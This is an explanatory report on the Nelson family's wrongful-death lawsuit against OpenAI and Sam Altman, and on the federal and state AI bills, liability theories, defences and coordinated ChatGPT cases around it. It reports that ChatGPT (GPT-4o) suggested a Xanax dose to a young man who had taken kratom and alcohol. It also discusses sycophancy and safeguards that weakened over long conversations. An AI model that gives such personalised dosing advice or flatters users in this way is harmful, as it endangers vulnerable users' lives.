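Tests could have caught the problem if they had included conversations like Nelson's. At the Senate hearing in September 2025, Blumenthal called for testing before release, Akin Gump noted. But the bill he and Hawley introduced that month would mainly test for catastrophic dangers, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. GPT-4o could have passed tests for those dangers and still suggested a dose of Xanax to a student.

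The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar focus. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, its purpose is to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. If the pause had been in force in May 2024 and GPT-4o had counted as advanced AI, OpenAI might not have been able to launch the model, which would have protected Nelson only very indirectly. The new federal agency, which PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also describes, could be more useful in cases like his if Congress gave it the job of testing health advice.

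A useful test would need a lot of conversations. If a model gives dangerous drug advice in a share *p* of relevant conversations, testers need roughly 3 divided by *p* independent ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

| Share of conversations that go wrong | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A law that only required companies to "test for safety" would let them run 50 short chats and truthfully report that they had found nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to specify the topics, the length of the conversations, the number of attempts and the failure rate that would block a release. Some tests should also include stored notes about a user, since ChatGPT had notes on Nelson's drug problem.

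The cost worries smaller companies more than it does OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* reported that Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, asked Congress at a House hearing in September 2025 for a national privacy law that would lower compliance costs. Testing rules could add to those costs, and a startup with five employees can't run the same testing programme as a company with hundreds of millions of users.

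Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting firms below a certain size, or by basing the number of required tests on how many people use the product. Tests with simulated users, like those in Salmani and Lewis's study, are also fairly cheap. But with a size exemption, the law would not cover some small services that people use for exactly this kind of advice.

### What would a liability law have changed?

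The AI LEAD Act comes closest to addressing Turner-Scott's question about who is responsible. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court, whatever the user's age. A plaintiff could win by showing that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. People could also sue over inadequate warnings.

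Nelson's family could cite ChatGPT's early refusals as an alternative design. OpenAI could reply that those refusals withheld useful information and that a model which refused less was better overall. A jury would have to compare the two designs, and the family would still have to show that the one OpenAI used caused his death.

If the AI LEAD Act had been in force before May 2024, the prospect of lawsuits might have led OpenAI to test GPT-4o's answers to drug questions more carefully before launching it. The size of this effect is uncertain because state law already exposed the company to lawsuits, and the family is relying on California law in its own case. The federal bill would matter more to families in states where courts are reluctant to treat software as a product.

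Hawley and Blumenthal have also proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects online services from lawsuits over what other people post. It probably doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over what its own model writes, and the bill would make that explicit. But Blumenthal said at the September 2025 hearing that this bill might not be enough to protect children.

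#### Is bad advice a defective product or protected speech?

Companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, and that the threat of damages would make them suppress lawful information. They have some precedent. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. The court worried that such claims would discourage authors and publishers from sharing ideas.

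A chatbot differs from a mushroom guide in ways that help the families. It writes a new answer for each person, can use stored information about them, and can ask a question before it replies. In May 2025, early in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The AI LEAD Act would be easier to defend if courts applied it to design choices, such as how a model uses its memory, than if they used it to punish particular statements.

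Liability for a single death could also ruin a small developer. The bill partly protects companies that build another firm's model into their own product, who would be liable mainly if they substantially changed or misused the model. Most of the risk therefore stays with the model's developer, who is usually better able to fix the model.

### Should the law require chatbots to refuse drug questions?

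None of the five bills would clearly require a chatbot to refuse an adult's questions about drugs, although the family wants the court to order such refusals. A strict refusal rule might well have prevented ChatGPT's last reply to Nelson. But it could not have stopped him from taking the drugs, and there are good reasons to worry about its effects on other people.

People who get a refusal may turn to less careful sources, such as forums, friends, dealers, or models that anyone can download and run without safeguards. Nelson first asked ChatGPT about kratom because he had found little information elsewhere, and after the refusal he still didn't know what was dangerous. This is a strong harm reduction argument against blanket refusals. A fixed block could also apply to a patient who asks whether a new prescription is safe with alcohol.

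At the House hearing in November 2025, Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, acknowledged both the value of chatbots and their "incredibly dangerous risks to some users" (Rev, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*). One witness suggested that chatbots could work like self-help books if they had clear limits "where they hand you off to a person" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Subcommittee on O&I Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots*).

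A law could let a chatbot explain that certain drug combinations stop people breathing, and describe the warning signs, but forbid it to suggest an amount for recreational use. It could also require the chatbot to refer users to a poison control line or the emergency services. Such a law would have removed the most dangerous part of ChatGPT's last reply to Nelson and kept the useful part. Some harm reduction workers would still object, because people who will take a drug anyway may take less if they know what a smaller amount is.

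No developer could promise that a model would follow a rule about refusals every time, so a regulator would have to set a maximum failure rate and use the kind of testing described above to check whether models exceed it.

### What is pre-emption, and why does it matter to families?

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. It matters to bereaved families because their right to sue usually comes from state law, including the rules on wrongful death and defective products. If Congress replaced those rules with a federal standard that only a government agency could enforce, a family might be unable to sue, even if the company had violated it.

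Whether a federal AI law would block claims under state law depends on how Congress writes it. A law that overrode only state laws written specifically for AI would probably leave ordinary negligence claims intact. If it overrode every state rule "relating to" AI, companies would argue that it blocked lawsuits too. Congress can prevent that argument with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive. It can also set a federal minimum and let states go further, as the AI LEAD Act would.

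Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules are unworkable. Fabrizio told the House hearing that the prospect "just stifles innovation completely", according to Broadband Breakfast. In the same month, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing whose title contrasted a national strategy with "Californication", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). The complaint has some force for a small company that sells in every state, but less for OpenAI, which already adjusts its products for different countries.

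Congress has so far resisted the broadest proposals to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn Republicans considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which Casar chairs, opposed it, calling state laws "the only recourse American consumers have" against harms from AI and citing chatbots and teenage suicides among its reasons. This was somewhat overstated, because some federal consumer law also applies to AI, but it was close to true for families seeking damages. Congress passed the defence bill without the measure.

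In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome, but keep general state laws on matters such as child protection and fraud. It also cautioned against open-ended liability. Under that approach, a lawsuit like the Nelson family's might survive, but Congress would be less likely to pass a bill like the AI LEAD Act.

Also in March, Blackburn released a draft bill that would override state laws on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. In exchange, it would require AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and it would let injured people sue over defective systems. Those duties would cover adult users as well as minors. The draft would probably be better for a family like Nelson's than the GUARD Act, even though it would override some state laws.

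### What have the states done, and who is writing their laws?

California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months after Nelson died. Operators must have a procedure to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. Minors get extra protections, including reminders to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law, which its attorney general enforces.

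California's definition of a companion chatbot could include ChatGPT, because it depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. But the law's main safety requirement concerns suicide and self-harm, and Nelson repeatedly asked how to avoid an overdose. OpenAI could have followed the law and ChatGPT could still have given him the same advice. Another California law that took effect on the same day prohibits AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional, but none of the published excerpts shows ChatGPT doing that.

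Families are still pressing states for more legislation. Adam Raine's parents were campaigning for chatbot protections in California in August 2026, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya lost her daughter Juliana to suicide within a year of Juliana starting to use chatbots at 13.

Montoya appears in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation published on the same day as the first reports of Turner-Scott's testimony. McQue reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. OpenAI has also helped write rules. In January 2026 it joined Common Sense Media, which later criticized ChatGPT for Teens, in backing a California ballot measure on AI safety for children.

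Companies often suggest wording to lawmakers, and a legislator with a small staff may need their knowledge of how the systems work to avoid writing a rule that no one can follow. But a company can also use the definitions to keep its own products outside a law that looks strict. For example, a bill that covers only chatbots marketed as companions can contain tough rules and heavy fines and still leave out general assistants, which far more people use. Nelson opened ChatGPT for help with his homework, and such a bill would not have covered it even after it told him that it loved him.

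## What does the family's lawsuit claim, and what must it prove?

The lawsuit makes nine claims, most of which require the family to prove that OpenAI designed or released ChatGPT badly and that this was a substantial cause of Sam Nelson's death. Causation will probably be harder to prove, because Nelson already had Xanax, had taken a great deal of it two weeks earlier and had been drinking. If a jury found him partly at fault, the family could still win but would receive less money.

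### Who is suing whom, and for what?

Lawyers from Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and a Yale Law School clinic represent the plaintiffs, Turner-Scott and Angus Scott. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California by mid-October 2026. Many of the earlier cases were about suicide or delusions. Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, told the Daily Journal that Nelson's case was the first of several in which the harm came from false medical or scientific information.

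The defendants are Altman and the companies that make up OpenAI. PPC Land lists OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI Group PBC, while Tech Justice Law's list of cases omits OpCo. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a similar lawsuit for another client, gives OpCo as an old name for OpenAI Group, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI Group took its present form in October 2025, after Nelson died, so the family argues that it inherited the earlier companies' liability.

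The family wants compensation and punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. It also wants the court to require that ChatGPT always refuse questions about illicit drugs, automatically end conversations during medical crises, and carry fuller safety warnings. It wants ChatGPT Health suspended until independent experts certify it as safe. Nelson never used ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched after his death, so the family would have to show that the product shares the faults of the chatbot he did use.

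### Was ChatGPT defectively designed?

Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The second test helps plaintiffs considerably because they have to show only that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

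Two of the same legal groups used both tests in a lawsuit over Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the lawyers in that case proposed safer alternatives, such as ending conversations about self-harm. Nelson's family can point to ChatGPT's early refusals as a safer alternative.

The family blames five design features: ChatGPT's memory, its human-like manner, its sycophancy, its limited view of earlier messages, and its encouragement to keep talking. Connecting each feature to the death is difficult. Sycophancy, for example, explains little about ChatGPT's last reply. It would be easier to prove the narrower claim that ChatGPT should never have suggested a dose of a sedative to someone who had just taken too much kratom.

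OpenAI could answer that a less restrictive chatbot gives many people useful health information. The family's complaint cites the company's figure that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. That figure helps both sides, since such heavy use increases the benefits but also exposes more people to any fault.

### Did OpenAI fail to warn him?

A company must warn users about risks that it knew of, or that experts could have known of, when it supplied the product. It doesn't have to warn them about obvious dangers. The family must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference.

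The claim is weak if it is only about the drugs, because ChatGPT told Nelson that the combination was dangerous. The family can argue that this warning was too mild and that the suggested amount undermined it. Their better argument is that OpenAI should have warned him about ChatGPT itself. The company acknowledged in August 2025, nearly three months after his death, that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. If staff knew this while Nelson was having his conversations with ChatGPT, the claim would be much stronger.

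OpenAI will probably rely on its general warnings, as it did when the radio host Mark Walters sued over false statements ChatGPT made about him. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reports that OpenAI cited its terms of use, in which it calls the chatbot "not fully reliable" and advises care when the stakes are high. OpenAI won that case in May 2025. But the person who read the statements about Walters knew they were false, whereas Nelson thought that ChatGPT "had to be right". A jury could conclude that the warnings were inadequate, or that Nelson would have ignored better ones.

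### Was OpenAI careless?

The family has filed separate negligence claims over ChatGPT's design and its warnings. These claims concern OpenAI's conduct. The family must show that the company owed Nelson a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused his death. The negligence claims would become very important if a judge decided that ChatGPT was not a product, because negligence law applies to services too.

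The main allegation is that OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o. According to PPC Land, the family says Altman brought the date forward to beat a Google announcement by one day, which cut months of planned safety testing to about a week. Bergman told the Daily Journal the testing took about ten days. The complaint quotes an OpenAI employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." It also cites the resignations of Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, within days of the launch.

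This would be good evidence of poor safety practice in general, but the link to drug advice is less clear. OpenAI's release tests were mostly about malicious users, so more weeks of the same tests might have missed the risk to a student asking whether he would be all right. The resignations don't show that either man was worried about drug advice.

Nelson also died more than a year after the launch. That makes the rush less relevant, but the family can argue that OpenAI had a year to find and correct the problem. The family alleges in its complaint that the personalised medical advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", as Bloomberg Law reported. If OpenAI was measuring this kind of failure and did little about it, its conduct in the year after the launch could matter more than its conduct in the week before.

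### Did ChatGPT practise medicine without a licence?

California has long made it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for people without a medical licence. The family is using that law to support a negligence claim. Jurors can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law, the violation caused the harm, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm.

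ChatGPT assessed Nelson's tolerance, predicted how a drug would affect someone of his weight and suggested an amount for his symptoms. That is closer to a consultation than to a magazine article, which gives every reader the same information. But it is unclear whether a law written for people covers a company that "practises" medicine through software. The lack of a licence may also do little to prove carelessness. In 1926 New York's highest court held that practising without a licence was not itself evidence of careless treatment, though the state's lawmakers later changed that rule.

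Tech Justice Law has made the same accusation on behalf of Scott Winters, a Florida man who says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI and Altman as defendants. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT was not designed to replace a clinician, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). That may have been the company's intention, but a court could give more weight to what the chatbot did.

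The Nelsons' case does not depend on whether ChatGPT's advice to Nelson was medicine, because jurors could find the advice careless without deciding that question. Similarly, in another lawsuit, the insurer Nippon Life accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence, but the National Law Review points out that a court could decide one of the insurer's other claims without ruling on that accusation.

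The family also cites the California law that forbids AI systems from implying that they are licensed professionals. Because the law took effect seven months after Nelson died, it supports the family's demand that OpenAI change ChatGPT more than their claim for damages.

### Why is Altman a defendant?

The family accuses Altman of "negligent undertaking". The family must show that he took on a task meant to protect users, such as overseeing safety, and did it carelessly in a way that increased the danger or led others to rely on him. It alleges that he personally overruled staff who had asked for more time to test GPT-4o.

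The claim against Altman is probably the family's weakest route to compensation. A chief executive isn't liable for everything a company does, so the family needs evidence of Altman's own decisions. It must then connect a decision about testing in May 2024 to a reply about Xanax a year later.

Evidence about Altman could still help the family win punitive damages from OpenAI. California allows these damages only if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and someone senior at the company took part in the conduct or approved it.

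### What do the remaining claims add?

The wrongful death claim covers the parents' own losses, such as their son's companionship and any support he would have given them. California does not compensate families for grief. The parents must first prove that OpenAI or Altman was legally at fault, so the claim has the same weaknesses as the others. A stepparent can usually make this claim only after adopting the child, which may be an additional problem for Scott but would not affect Turner-Scott.

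In the survival action, Nelson's estate takes over the claims he could have brought if he had lived. California doesn't allow punitive damages for wrongful death alone, but an estate can seek them.

The last claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. A court can order a company to change its practices or return money under this law, but cannot award damages. The person suing must have lost money or property because of the practice. A subscription fee might count, if Nelson paid one.

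### Would he have died without the advice?

According to Gizmodo, the complaint's central claim is that Nelson died because he followed medical advice that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to give. To prove this, the family must show that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in his death. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only or main cause, but it must be more than trivial. Conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the person would have died without it.

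If the case is about the final reply, the family has to show that Nelson took Xanax because of it, that he would not have taken it otherwise, and that he would have survived without it. The standard of proof is more likely than not. To use invented numbers, suppose a juror thinks each of these claims is 80% likely and that they are independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which barely meets the standard. If each is 70% likely, the chance falls to about 34%, which is too low even though each claim is likely on its own.

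The timing suggests that the reply influenced him, but the amount of Xanax in his blood would be better evidence. A level consistent with the dose ChatGPT had suggested would imply that he followed the advice, and a much higher one that he made his own decision.

OpenAI has a strong argument that Nelson would have taken Xanax anyway. He brought it up himself, he had a supply, and he had taken a very large amount in mid-May without any published advice to do so. But he asked before he took it, which someone who had already decided would have less reason to do, and many of his earlier questions were attempts to avoid an overdose.

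It would be enough for the family to show that Nelson would have survived without the Xanax, even if Xanax alone could not have killed him. Whether he would have survived is a question for toxicologists. Alcohol and kratom were already slowing his breathing, and if he had actually taken 7-OH, the stronger drug related to kratom, the Xanax may have contributed less than it seems.

OpenAI can also argue that Nelson ignored ChatGPT's condition about drinking, since he had drunk alcohol. The family can answer that a safe chatbot would have first asked him whether he had been drinking.

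The answer also depends on which reply the family thinks ChatGPT should have given:

| Safer reply | Why it might have saved him | Why it might not have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plain refusal | It would have contained no amount and no encouragement. | He had the pills, and ChatGPT had told him two weeks earlier that Xanax could help with nausea from kratom. |
| An explanation of the danger, with a question about alcohol | He wanted to avoid an overdose and might have listened. | He had previously asked ChatGPT not to tell him about medical dangers. |
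| Urgent advice to call for help | Emergency workers could have supported his breathing. | He would have had to make the call or wake someone while intoxicated. |

The family's case is probably strongest if it focuses on the explanation and the call for help, because a refusal alone would have left Nelson sick, with Xanax nearby.

The family can also argue that months of advice encouraged the drug use that led to Nelson's final night. CBS News reported the family's claim that he would still be alive if ChatGPT's programming had not been flawed. This argument doesn't depend on one reply, but it is harder to test. Nelson was asking about kratom in 2023, when ChatGPT was still refusing him. ChatGPT's memory recorded a serious drug problem by 3 June 2024, only three weeks after GPT-4o launched, so the new model can hardly have created the problem by itself, though it may have made it worse.

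### How would his own choices affect the result?

Under California's comparative fault system, jurors divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm, including the victim, and the court reduces the damages by the victim's share. The family could recover some damages even if the jury found Nelson mostly responsible. The same rule applies to strict product liability claims.

If a jury valued the parents' loss of companionship at $10 million and assigned 50% of the fault to Nelson, 10% to whoever supplied the Xanax and 40% to OpenAI, OpenAI would pay $4 million. California does not make one defendant cover another's share of such losses, so OpenAI has a financial reason to blame the drug suppliers as well as Nelson.

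Nelson's addiction would not excuse the company. A victim's vulnerability is generally not a defense, and ChatGPT had stored a note about his drug problem. American courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death. That is a problem for the families in many of the other ChatGPT cases, but not for Nelson's, because his death was an accident.

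### Which defences has OpenAI raised?

OpenAI has said publicly that the version of ChatGPT Nelson used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Neither statement is a complete legal defence. The company's filings in other cases are a better guide to what it will argue. In a motion published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers seeking to bring eight earlier ChatGPT lawsuits together said they expected OpenAI to use the same defences in all of them.

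#### ChatGPT is a service

OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in filings in those grouped cases, according to the National Law Review. If a judge agreed that ChatGPT was not a product, the two strict liability claims would fail. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that classifying a chatbot as a product exposes its maker to a developed body of law that some consider "highly punitive".

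Courts have disagreed on similar questions. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products under product liability law, but allowed a negligence claim to continue. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in 2025. Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring that case, summarised the ruling as meaning that the company's language model is a product, but the ruling covered only defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. Neither decision binds the San Francisco court.

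Nelson's case is close to that dividing line. His family blames the way OpenAI built ChatGPT, but the dangerous part of the last reply was advice. A judge might therefore let the jury consider the missing safeguards and the use of memory but exclude claims about the words themselves.

#### Free speech

It is unclear whether OpenAI has raised a free speech defense in any of the ChatGPT death cases. Character.AI raised one in Garcia's case, and Tech Justice Law acknowledges that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights. OpenAI could similarly argue that adults have a right to receive information about drugs.

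A First Amendment defence would not necessarily defeat the claim about warnings. Courts have declined to treat the First Amendment as an automatic bar to such claims, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The defence is more promising against the fixed refusals the family wants, because an order to refuse all questions on a subject would also block accurate information for millions of other people.

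#### Section 230

According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, OpenAI raised Section 230 in the Raine case. That law protects companies from liability for content that other people post, but not for content that the companies helped to create.

ChatGPT wrote the advice to Nelson, even though it had learned from other people's text and was answering his question. Asked about Section 230, Bergman told the Daily Journal, "We're not talking about third-party content." He has an interest in that answer, but the two members of Congress who wrote the law, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said it doesn't cover generative AI. The National Law Review considers a Section 230 defence very unlikely to succeed.

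Even social media companies, which mostly show other people's posts, have struggled to defend against claims about their own designs with Section 230. In November 2025, a California judge rejected their arguments again and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

#### Terms of use and user choice

OpenAI argued in the Raine case that Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported that OpenAI also said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. The company also cited risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT, according to Particle.news.

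OpenAI could point out that Nelson sometimes manipulated its rules to get answers, that ChatGPT sometimes warned him, and that he had a drug problem. These would be reasonable grounds for reducing damages, but they are less convincing as a complete defence. A company must plan for misuse that it can foresee, and OpenAI's written rules for GPT-4o mentioned drug use. ChatGPT also kept answering him. Nelson was 16 or 17 when he began using ChatGPT, and California lets people cancel many contracts they made as minors, so his family might challenge the terms of use. OpenAI could reply that he accepted them by continuing to use ChatGPT after he turned 18.

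In September 2026, OpenAI used a different argument against a lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make in Nelson's case, because he told ChatGPT about his drug use and was himself the person in danger.

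### Does AB 316 apply to a death in 2025?

AB 316 is a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI could not escape responsibility by arguing that GPT-4o had chosen to give the advice by itself. It could still dispute causation, say that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame Nelson and other people. (The law is section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code; PPC Land gives the number as 1741.46.)

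The family cites AB 316, but Nelson died seven months before it took effect. California courts presume that a new law doesn't apply to past events unless lawmakers clearly intended it to. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that tobacco companies kept their legal immunity for what they did while it was in force, even though lawmakers had since repealed it. OpenAI could use that decision to argue that the state can't take away a defence after the event.

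The family has two reasonable replies. The first is that AB 316 controls what a defendant may argue in court, and courts often apply new trial rules to cases over earlier events. This lawsuit also began after the law took effect. The second is that AB 316 did not take away a good defence, because blaming the machine was never a good defence for the company that built it.

It is uncertain which side would win that argument, but the outcome may not matter much. None of OpenAI's reported defences depends on ChatGPT having acted autonomously, and AB 316 would not affect the dispute over causation.

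## Where does the lawsuit stand in December 2026?

The latest confirmed step in the family's lawsuit is its filing in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. Nobody has publicly reported a ruling or a trial date. On 1 December, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 similar lawsuits against OpenAI in a coordinated proceeding, California's procedure for bringing similar cases from different courts before one judge. No public source confirms that the Nelson case is one of the 33.

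### Has the Nelson case joined the other lawsuits?

In May, the family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law listed the case as active and gave the filing date as its last update. In an ordinary California case, plaintiffs have 60 days to deliver the complaint to the defendant, who then has 30 days to respond. On that schedule, OpenAI's response would have been due by about 10 August. But the two sides can agree on more time, and a judge can pause the deadlines, so the lack of a reported response does not mean that OpenAI missed a deadline.

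Nelson's parents sued in the same court and over the same model as the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases, and two of the parents' legal groups were among those that asked for the coordination. Other plaintiffs have tried to attach their cases to the coordinated proceeding when filing them. Paul Hebert, who founded a group for people harmed by AI, sued OpenAI six days before Nelson's parents did and filed his case as related, according to Tech Observer.

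The lawyers originally called the proceeding "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but Nelson's parents are suing over an accidental overdose. A judge has to approve each case added later, and the parties can object. It is unclear whether anyone has asked to add the Nelson case and, if so, whether Schulman has agreed.

### How did the coordinated proceeding begin?

In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits asked the courts to coordinate their cases with an eighth, Raine v. OpenAI. By the hearing on 30 January 2026, four more cases were under consideration. Judge Stephen Murphy approved the request for all twelve in an order dated 3 February, which the Superior Court of California published. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, probably because the plaintiffs' list included another case that Murphy left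 out for lack of proper notice.

OpenAI supported coordination. The Raine family opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son killed her. The law firm Edelson PC represents both. The Raines had sued first, so they probably had the most to lose from a delay.

Murphy then paused all twelve cases until they had a permanent judge. During the pause, OpenAI could not pursue challenges to the complaints, and neither side could ask the court to force the other to hand over evidence. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, ordered the cases coordinated in San Francisco.

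On 4 August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He told the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would change the team if they did not.

### Has the judge ruled on OpenAI's arguments?

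Schulman's August order is the latest reported, and it concerned only the plaintiffs' lawyers. No ruling has been reported in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) calls a central legal question.

OpenAI could raise that question early through a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims that would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. If Schulman rejected it, the families could continue but would still have to prove their allegations.

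In a related case, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). First County Bank's case concerns the same deaths. Seeborg decided only that the federal case could continue alongside the state one, because the state case would not resolve all the claims. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

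The coordinated cases have also become more varied. The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that all eight original cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, published on 1 December 2026, profiles a newer plaintiff, Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with Mathias that March and April, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If he is right, OpenAI can't answer his case by pointing to that withdrawal.

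That could help Nelson's parents argue that the danger did not end with GPT-4o. But it may also require the judge to separate the cases by model, since evidence about GPT-4o's launch would prove little about a later model's launch.

### What would coordination change for one family?

Under coordination, unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own complaint and has to prove its own losses. A jury could find OpenAI responsible for one death but not another.

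#### Shared evidence

The lawyers who asked for coordination expected terabytes of electronic records and interviews with many witnesses. Sharing that work would save Nelson's parents a lot of money. OpenAI would not have to produce the same records about GPT-4o's launch for every family, and Sam Altman might give evidence once instead of dozens of times.

The lawyers in the early cases will concentrate on suicide and delusions, but Nelson's parents also need OpenAI's tests of drug advice, its full records of their son's chats, and any data on how often GPT-4o refused questions about drugs. If their case joins the group, someone on the plaintiffs' side will have to make sure the shared requests cover these.

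#### Early test trials

In large coordinated proceedings, judges often try a few cases first, in what lawyers call bellwether trials. Both sides learn from them how juries react to the evidence and roughly how much a claim might be worth in a settlement. The verdicts don't decide the remaining cases.

In March 2026, a jury in California's lawsuits over social media addiction found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The plaintiffs won even though Judge Carolyn Kuhl had earlier ruled that the platforms were not products. Nelson's parents could likewise win on negligence even if the court rules that ChatGPT is not a product.

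A verdict for OpenAI in the first ChatGPT trial would not bind Nelson's parents, because they would not have been parties. If OpenAI lost, other families could ask the court to stop it from disputing the same issue again, such as whether it had tested GPT-4o carelessly. Judges are cautious about allowing this, especially when juries have reached different verdicts. A published appeal decision would have a much greater effect, because it would bind every trial court in California.

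The Nelson case would be an unusual choice for a first test trial. It concerns an adult's accidental death, so its result would not tell the lawyers much about how a jury would decide a suicide case. But a judge who wanted to test different kinds of claims might choose it for that reason.

#### Timing

Joining the group could mean a long wait. The first verdict in the social media cases came about three years after the courts brought them together. At the same pace, the first ChatGPT verdict would come in early 2029. It could come sooner, because the OpenAI proceeding has 33 cases, compared with nearly 3,000 in the social media proceeding. Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* reports that even after the first social media verdict, Kuhl was scheduling further trials for March 2027.

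California generally requires a case to reach trial within five years of filing, which would be May 2031 for Nelson's parents. Court-ordered pauses can extend that limit. If their case stays outside the coordinated group, they might get a trial sooner and would have more control over it, but they would have to pay for more of the work themselves. OpenAI might also ask the judge to add the case to the group, since the company supported coordination in January.

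### How does Raine v. OpenAI compare?

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, seven weeks before Nelson's death. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in August 2025, in what their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) call the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company. They allege that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The case has been in the coordinated proceeding since February 2026, and no trial date is publicly known.

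Both families blame GPT-4o and accuse OpenAI of rushing its launch. The Raines expect to show that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever quit over it, according to Tech Justice Law. Such evidence could also help Nelson's parents.

The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the Raines can argue that the company detected the danger and failed to act. No comparable count exists for Nelson's messages about drugs. OpenAI's records might show that it flagged many of them, or that it did not monitor for drug use at all. Either finding could help his parents, but flagged messages would be better evidence that the company knew about the danger to him in particular.

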